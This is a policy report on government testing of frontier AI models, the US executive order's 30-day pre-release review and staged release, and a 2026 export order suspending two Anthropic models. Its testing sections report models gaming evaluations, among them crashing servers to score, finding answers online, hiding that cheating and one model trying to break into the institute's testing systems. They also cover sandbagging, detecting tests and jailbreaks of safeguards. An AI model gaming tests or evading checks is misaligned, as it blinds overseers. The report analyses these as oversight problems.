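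CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had already rewritten its two earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then it had done 40-odd evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This matters most for weapons, because a tester who asks a model about nuclear design has to know the right answer, and both the question and the answer may be secret.

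CAISI doesn't have all the necessary expertise, so it borrows some through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce began in November 2024 with the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members jointly develop tests and do red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This work covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

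One of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies for use in their own work. This matters to labs because the NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If CAISI finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks, the NSA's defenders will treat that as a warning, but its hackers may want to use the model themselves.

### What the lab hands over

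Labs have given testers much more access than an ordinary customer account provides. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then adapt it to get past one layer of defence after another. They also received a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. By comparing a jailbroken model with this version, testers can judge whether the jailbreak recovers the model's full ability or only a weaker form of it.

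Anthropic also gave testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on forbidden content, and live scores from its classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for harmful material. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI, including the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so testers could keep testing after an ordinary attacker would have lost access.

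Testing also took up the labs' engineers' time. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI about once a week and built special configurations for it, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases.

The computing power needed for testing is easy to overlook. AISI's ten attempts to test Mythos Preview on one simulated network, The Last Ones, could have used up to a billion tokens in total. A lab that limits how fast testers can use the model also limits what they can find, so an agreement should settle speed and cost in advance. It should also say which version the testers will get and what happens if the lab improves the model in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

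### Measuring what the model can do

CAISI runs automated tests of programming, reasoning and mathematics, and works with other agencies on hacking, chemistry and biology. UK AISI has published more about its methods, especially for hacking. It usually gives a model five attempts at each of its harder capture-the-flag challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It gives the latest models ten attempts on the simulated networks.

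Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. Mythos Preview's 3 successes out of 10 on The Last Ones are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). The newer version's 6 out of 10 is consistent with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that luck could explain the difference. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed, so the improvement was probably real, but an official couldn't conclude from these results that the model became twice as good.

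UK AISI can have the developers' filters switched off for these tests. One 2026 exercise covered seven models and 122 attempts on two simulated networks. AISI also gave these models access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has already got past the safeguards, not to an ordinary customer using the public product.

A high score doesn't mean much until someone has checked how the model got it. CAISI had trusted the scores from its past evaluations until Hamin and Edelman, writing for it in late 2025, searched the records for cheating. In an internal test called CVE-Bench, models are supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but in at least 4.8% of the records, the model got credit by overwhelming the server until it crashed. In Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, models found the answers online in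 at least 0.3% of the records.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. All five models in the study tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. In one case, the institute had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

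To find out whether a model cheated on a test, people have to read the test records, with help from other AI models, because the model's own account can't be relied on. When AISI's staff asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI checks the records for every capability result it publishes, and believes that cheating hasn't inflated any of those results. The checking takes time, though, and may not be enough to make a result reliable. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests models.

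### Attacking the safeguards

Safeguard tests measure how much work it takes to bypass a model's protections. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so checking only whether a jailbreak exists is not very useful. But the effort required can differ greatly. Of two models released six months apart, AISI found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, at least for certain kinds of request. A good report on safeguards therefore includes how long the attack took, how much skill it needed, and whether the developer would have noticed it.

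The best-documented exercise is UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent (which carries out tasks on a computer for its user) in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past all the defences together and obtain biological help. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed some of its software, corrected how it enforced its rules, and retrained some classifiers. It also closed gaps in the product's set-up that had let harmful material through unscreened.

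By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. UK AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans, and they could also see the monitors' reasoning. Some of the flaws they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover.

In Anthropic's exercise, CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They found ways to disguise harmful requests or mislead the classifiers. Anthropic fixed many of these flaws one by one, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the design, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. Such cases are the best argument for testing before release, because a design is easier to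 change before customers depend on it. Anthropic gave no figures for how much stronger the safeguards became.

Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to tell and had good reasons to present the work as a success. AISI publicly welcomed the accounts, which suggests it didn't object to how they described its part. The accounts still show more than a list of model names and test dates would.

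### Reports, fixes and retests

CAISI's July 2025 exercise with ChatGPT Agent shows how quickly a report can lead to a fix. The testers used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. They found two new flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites.

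At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Then its testers combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The public product had been vulnerable until then, however, so this was a success for continued testing rather than for testing before release.

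A fix can fail or open a new gap, so testers need to attack the repaired version too. UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with the institute attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it, and the institute attacking it again. Testers need to try new attacks as well as the old one, because the lab may have blocked the old one without fixing the underlying weakness. Testers should also rerun the capability tests if the lab has changed the model itself.

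The lab gets its model tested by skilled attackers it would struggle to hire, some of whom know from intelligence work how real attackers behave. It can also tell customers that a government has tested its model. Customers may take this for approval, although CAISI doesn't approve models. In return, the lab gives outsiders an unprotected model and a guide to its defences, both of which would be very valuable to anyone who hacked the testers. A bad result could also delay a launch or reach officials who have other quarrels with the company.

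Officials get early warning of what is coming, and practical knowledge they couldn't get from a company's own report. They also come to depend on the lab's goodwill, because a lab that dislikes the testers' report can offer less access next time, and the testers know this when they write it.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 300 times to get forbidden help from a model, and fail every time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that the testers can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

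(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of failed attempts.

A model can pass a test of 300 attacks and still be likely to fail against a more persistent attacker. Suppose each attack has a 0.1% chance of success. All 300 attacks would fail about 74% of the time, because 0.999^300 ≈ 0.74. But an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

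Testers can lower the limit by making more attempts, but it gets expensive:

| Attempts without a success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Chance that 1,000 tries succeed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 1% |

Even these numbers overstate how much assurance testing provides, because they assume independent attempts. If 300 attempts are all variations on the same idea, they are closer to one attempt than to 300. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and once they find a universal jailbreak they can keep using it.

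A developer that monitors its service can stop an attacker before they make 1,000 attempts. Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of noticing each failed attempt and closing the account. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 39%. A reviewer therefore needs to know how good the monitoring is, and how easily someone can open a new account, before deciding how much weight to give a clean test result. This protection doesn't apply if the attacker has downloaded the weights, because the developer can't cut off their access.

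### How testing fails

Testers often have little time. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, and its title describes it as preliminary. A lab with a launch date has a strong incentive to keep testing brief. Testers who get a model only after release, as UK AISI did with Claude Mythos 5.1, can still find flaws. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that they miss the period when the lab can change the safeguards before launch.

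More time for testing wouldn't catch everything. Before Anthropic let Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company, it ran a new 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the security think tank IST. IST argues that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main means of control. Anthropic had been most concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a day and probably in a month too, so IST's argument seems right for this kind of risk. It is weaker for biological misuse, where most of what matters happens in a conversation that testers can stage.

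Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and even how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. Attackers don't have to keep to those limits. AISI's result for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones rests on ten attempts, but at about $85 an attempt, a criminal group could make 1,000 for $85,000. Results also depend on the tools and instructions that testers give the model, and on how persistent the testers are. If CAISI's team had stopped when the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent looked useless, it might have reported them as harmless.

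A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. It might follow rules that it would otherwise break, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. The experiment showed that an agent can learn a lot about where it is, but not that the agent behaved differently as a result.

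If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the table above is no help, because even 300,000 clean attempts would show only how it behaves in tests it recognises. Testers can make tests look more like real work. AISI does this by simulating the work models do when they help with safety research inside AI companies. It used this method on unreleased versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage the research. Testers can also look for sandbagging directly, and in 2025 AISI compared ten ways of detecting it. Neither approach removes the need to monitor a model after release.

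This work takes skilled people, and CAISI is short of them. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In March 2026, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster. In April, the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was also running the centre. By then other staff had left, and the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

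The TRAINS Taskforce makes up for some of this by drawing on experts from other agencies, such as nuclear physicists at national laboratories, so CAISI doesn't have to employ them itself. But these experts have other jobs, and those who know about weapons don't necessarily know how to get the best out of a model or read the records of its attempts. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is some evidence that labs find the testing useful.

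Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

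## The thirty-day review and release in stages

Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary process in which a developer lets officials examine a new model for up to 30 days, then gives it to trusted partners, and later releases it to everyone. The partners are meant to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers have an equally good tool. The White House finished a framework with the detailed rules in August 2026 but has not published it.

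### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to design the process: Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department. Commerce therefore only advises on the design, although CAISI, which is part of Commerce, has done most of the government's testing. The Director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models.

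The framework must let developers ask during a model's development whether it will count as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners. The order has no rule for disagreements over a partner.

The order makes access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't spell out the terms. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to study them carefully before opting in. The condition on use may be the most important one for a lab to negotiate, because an agreement that covered only secrecy would leave the NSA free to use the model in its own operations. Insider-risk terms address the possibility that someone with legitimate access might copy the weights or tip off a rival.

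Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that the administration had little choice, because a compulsory scheme would need a basis in statute and the order doesn't claim one.

Section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what officials can do under section 3, not what they can do under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab couldn't sue under it if officials ignored section 3(c). Some critics already say the arrangement is effectively licensing.

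### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, developers give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as Gold correctly reported in July. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. News reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release, which comes later. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* does so, and Fortune (2026) put the window before "broader release".

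The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. The gap could be a week or six months. The order also doesn't require a partner stage. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government ten days.

The mistake may come from an earlier draft. In May, press reports described a draft with a window of at least 90 days before public release. Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May, and the order he signed on 2 June had a 30-day window. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the change as a trim. But if the press reports were right, the cut was smaller than it sounds, because the draft's window ended at public release and the final order's ends at release to partners. Under the draft, a model finished on 1 March could have reached the public on 30 May. Under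 the final order, it would reach the public on the same date if it spent 30 days with the government and 60 with partners.

People who saw the drafts disagree about what else changed. At a Senate hearing on 3 June, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, called the order a "watered-down" version of one he had seen, which he said went beyond strictly voluntary participation by industry in cyber defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change was a tighter deadline for setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws, from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent and the press both describe a cut from 90 days to 30, but of different things. They may have been talking about different drafts. Reportedly, an even earlier draft, never signed, would have made the review mandatory.

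### What is known of the August framework

A White House official confirmed that the administration had met the order's 1 August deadline for the framework. On 4 August, White House staff went over the framework with selected companies. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, and the White House has chosen not to publish it. Companies had sent back edits to a draft, but officials at the August meeting didn't let them scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so even the companies that attended are partly relying on memory.

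Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed and spoke anonymously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August has the fullest account.

| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Participation is voluntary, and the window is up to 30 days before release to partners | Official: the order |
| The NSA Director designates models after consulting the National Cyber Director and others | Official: the order |
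| The NSA is discussing access with developers | Official: its deputy director |
| Only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks count | Leaked |
| High-security hosting, with detailed logs of who uses the model | Leaked |
| Limits on employees' access during the 30 days | Leaked |
| Officials from several offices take part in the review | Leaked |
| Developers should submit a version close to the one they will release | Leaked |
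| Who qualifies as a trusted partner, and whether allied governments can | Unknown |

The limit on employees' access could be the most burdensome requirement for a lab, but the leaked wording doesn't make clear whose employees it means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes it to mean the lab's own staff. If she is right, a lab would have to stop or reduce its own use of its best model for up to a month, and labs now rely on their models for much of their programming and research. The limit would also have a safety benefit, because an unreleased model can do damage inside a company or from its network, and most proposals for reviewing models before release have not covered internal use.

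The request for near-final versions makes testers' results more likely to apply to the product that customers get. UK AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview didn't have this advantage. But the request also leaves the lab little time to change the model. If testers report a serious weakness on day 25, the lab has five days to fix it, and the testers have to check the fix in the same five days. In practice, either the lab agrees to a delay or the partners get a model with a known weakness.

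It is also unclear who runs a review from day to day. The order gives the National Cyber Director, who heads ONCD, a consulting role in designing the process and designating models. The NSA's formal role is larger, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, access could mean using a service that the company hosts, running the model inside a government-controlled environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. The risks to the lab vary widely, since running a model in a government environment may require handing over the weights. Kosiba didn't say whether the review process was fully running or whether any developer had let the NSA use an unreleased model.

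In September, sources told Axios that companies still didn't know how to start a review, who would see their models or which models counted as covered. One said the definition amounted to officials telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* a hidden effort by the agency, connected with an urgent warning about encryption, and compared it to "a secret regulatory regime". If the report is accurate, the NSA's influence over releases goes well beyond the role the order gives it.

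The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but sees none for hiding how the programme works. That seems right, because secrecy makes the tests harder to game, but a lab couldn't do much with the name of the office that receives the model or the rules on who may use it. Another policy analyst, Sam Hammond, has filed a freedom of information request for the text.

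### A model finished on 1 March

Suppose a lab finishes a model on 1 March and uses the whole 30 days. The order doesn't fix the length of the partner stage, so the calendar below assumes another 30 days.

| Date | Stage | Who has the model |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | The developer asks whether the model will count as covered | The lab |
| 1 March | The developer finishes the model and gives the government access | The lab and government testers |
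| 1 to 31 March | Officials test it, the lab fixes what it can, and officials test it again | The lab (perhaps with limits) and government testers |
| 31 March to 30 April | Partners search their software for flaws and write patches | The above and trusted partners |
| 30 April | Public release | Anyone, with safeguards |

A delay in January or February makes almost no difference, because the model isn't ready yet. But a lab that waits until 1 March to ask whether its model is covered could lose days or weeks before testing begins.

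The harm from a delay in March depends on what other developers are doing. Suppose another company will release an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking on 1 July, whatever this lab does. Partners who start on 31 March have 92 days to prepare. If the government's review runs a month late and they start on 30 April, they have 62 days, so they lose about a third of their preparation time. If no comparable model is coming, the lab can postpone public release by a month too, and the partners lose no preparation time. The lab then loses a month of sales, and everyone else waits a month longer for a better model.

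Officials should usually assume that another developer will soon have a comparable model. Leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and rival closed models are often closer. So delaying defenders' access usually does more harm than delaying the public release. It would make sense for officials to finish the tests that partners' access depends on first and continue the others in April. Testing whether a determined user can get past the public version's filters, for instance, is less urgent while only vetted organisations have the model.

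The opposite mistake is to shorten the partner stage to protect the public release date. If the review overruns by two weeks and the release date stays at 30 April, partners get two weeks instead of four. A lab under commercial pressure will find this tempting, since the partners are unlikely to complain in public.

### GPT-5.6 and the models after it

The closest thing to a public trial of this process took place before the framework existed. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the most capable called Sol, and released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

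Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer and called this the first American frontier model launched under a government-managed access list. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI didn't name them.

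OpenAI's test results may explain why officials were cautious. On ExploitBench, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" level for hacking in its safety policy, and better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. It also admitted that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

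The preview was also meant to find out how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. When a filter flags a risky answer, a larger model can pause it and review the conversation. Security professionals often trigger such filters, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it. Before the launch, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but that kind of search can't show how many honest users a filter will annoy. Testing with even 20 real customers gives some idea of that number.

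The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the models would be available to everyone two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reports that a source said the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense, because OpenAI didn't legally need permission but waited after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic.

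Those 13 days probably didn't make much software safer. Twenty organisations can't repair much in two weeks, and members of Project Glasswing had been working with a model of similar exploit-writing ability since April. The delay was probably more useful in giving officials time to test the model and get comfortable with it. OpenAI argued that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. The company said it had accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wide release, and that it wanted a repeatable process for later models.

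Much less is known about the releases that followed. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. This is the clearest public sign that labs are using the process. Astra is also a more serious case than GPT-5.6, because it was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. But Altman's comment doesn't show how long the review took, which agencies took part or whether they asked for changes.

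There appears to be no comparable public statement about a review under the order for Gemini 4, the later GPT-6 models or the Claude models after Mythos 5. The labs may have skipped the review, or submitted their models and agreed not to disclose it. The NSA may also have decided that some of the models weren't covered. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have separate agreements with CAISI, so some federal testing is likely even without a review under the order. A lab could clear up most of this without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the dates when officials had the model and stating whether they tested the released version.

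### Time to patch

Staging is useful because a capable model helps attackers sooner than it helps defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it the day they find it, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker is likely to exploit a flaw before the defender can fix it.

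The last step is often the slowest. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines install a patch every *h* days. The share still exposed after *t* days is:

share exposed = 0.5^(t/h)

| Time for half the machines to install the patch | Exposed after 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (software that updates itself) | 5% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 30 days | 50% | 25% | 13% |
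| 90 days (equipment that can't easily be switched off) | 79% | 63% | 50% |

The installation times are only illustrative, but the pattern should hold. A month's head start could protect most people who use a web browser but would do little for a water utility that updates its control system twice a year. The table also overstates the protection a head start gives, because it starts counting when the patch is ready. If partners spend the first three weeks of a 30-day stage finding flaws and writing patches, only nine days are left to install them, and even among self-updating machines, 41% are still exposed on release day.

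Publishing a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program. As more people get models that can turn a known flaw into a working attack, machines that haven't installed a published patch become easier to attack. Organisations that can't patch quickly need other protection, such as taking the vulnerable system off the internet, and partners should warn them early enough to arrange it.

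The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is supposed to speed this up by coordinating the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. When many companies use similar models to search the same popular program for flaws, its maintainers can receive the same report dozens of times, along with false reports. Curl's maintainers confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported. Unless someone else sorts the reports, volunteer maintainers may have no time to fix the flaws.

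The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline for creating it. According to the announcement, the programme had already begun to receive and rank reports of flaws. Officials declined to name the companies involved, and the announcement doesn't say how many flaws have been fixed. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but agreed that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would still be useful, since *Project Glasswing*'s May update suggested that finding flaws was no longer the hard part.

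Gold Eagle can't make anyone take part. Warner told Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put the banks and national security at risk. Companies also have reasons to hold back, and Ropes & Gray warns that a court could later order a company to hand over the information it had shared about its flaws. A 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information gives some protection, but only for the kinds of information it covers. A central list of unfixed flaws would also be very valuable to a thief. Companies may reasonably ask, too, whether the NSA, which helped set up the clearinghouse, can use what they report in its own hacking. Public rules on this would probably make more of them willing to join.

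### Choosing the partners

The case for a short list of partners is strongest when they maintain software that many others use. If the maintainers of a popular operating system get a model early and use it to repair the system, every hospital and bank that runs it benefits, even without access to the model. Giving the same model to one bank mainly protects that bank, and also gives it an advantage over its competitors in programming, research and everything else the model does well. A government that wanted the most protection for the least unfairness would start with maintainers, then add organisations whose specialised systems nobody else can check, such as power companies.

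The order partly supports this. Its stated aims for early access are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. It also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. But few small utilities employ anyone who could use a powerful model to produce a list of repairs. They would need help from a contractor or a federal agency, and CISA has been losing staff.

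Exclusion harms security less than it might seem, at least while the stages are short, because ordinary attackers don't have the model during the partner stage either, unless someone leaks it or breaks into a partner's account. An excluded company is worse off on the day of public release because its software hasn't had the early search that its competitors' software has. The commercial harm starts earlier and grows every week. That gives officials another reason to keep the partner stage as short as patching allows and to restrict partners to defensive work during it.

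Favouritism is harder to assess because outsiders don't know who the partners are. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing them against companies in conflict with the administration. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes a similar argument from the left. It gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly giving the Republican Party's national committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen or rejected a partner for political reasons, but the worry isn't far-fetched, because the Pentagon had already labelled one leading lab a supply chain risk during a contract dispute.

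Leaving the choice to the labs has problems too. A lab has a reason to pick its biggest customers, or companies it hopes will become customers, and it may know little about which power companies foreign hackers are targeting. Officials know more about the threats and can spot a partner whose own security is poor. Joint selection could combine the strengths of labs and officials if each had to give reasons that someone else could check, but the order doesn't require either to do so.

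Secrecy also affects companies that want to submit a model. The White House invited only some developers to the August meeting, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that the rest could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to rules they hadn't seen. Smaller labs told Nolan that they feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. But a lab outside the framework doesn't have to wait for a 30-day review, which could help it catch up with the leaders. Overall, the framework could increase or reduce competition, but the largest labs have the advantage of having edited a draft.

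Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed the remaining uncertainties in *The Many Open Questions*, including whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Publishing it would not settle who gets early access, since the reported contents don't include a list of partners or any criteria for choosing them. Officials and labs could release the partners' names once a model is public, when a thief could no longer use them to decide whose account to hijack. Anthropic named eleven of Glasswing's partners the day it announced the project.

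## Restricting a model after release: the export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and within hours nobody could use either model. The US government had never before restricted a frontier model that was already on sale. The order lasted 18 days and ended before any court ruled on it, so nobody knows for certain whether it was lawful.

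### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted defenders on Tuesday 9 June. Officials knew about the launch beforehand, according to accounts from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who said the government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

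Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 that week, found a way around some of its safeguards, and told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed as almost an accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

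The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. Herrera and Nolan report that the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Anthropic did neither by the deadline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

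### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

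Blocking internet addresses outside the United States wouldn't have been enough, because a Canadian student in Boston has an American address and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking was even harder for business customers, because a company in Ohio that has built Fable into its own product may have foreign staff and customers whom Anthropic never sees. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but individual licences suit a manufacturer with a few dozen foreign buyers, whereas Anthropic said Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people.

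The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on such employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

By Anthropic's account, officials had asked for a global shutdown that afternoon, so they can't have been very surprised when it happened. Export law gave them no direct way to stop Americans in the United States from using a model, but a rule about foreigners had the same effect because the company couldn't apply it to foreigners alone.

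### Two accounts of one finding

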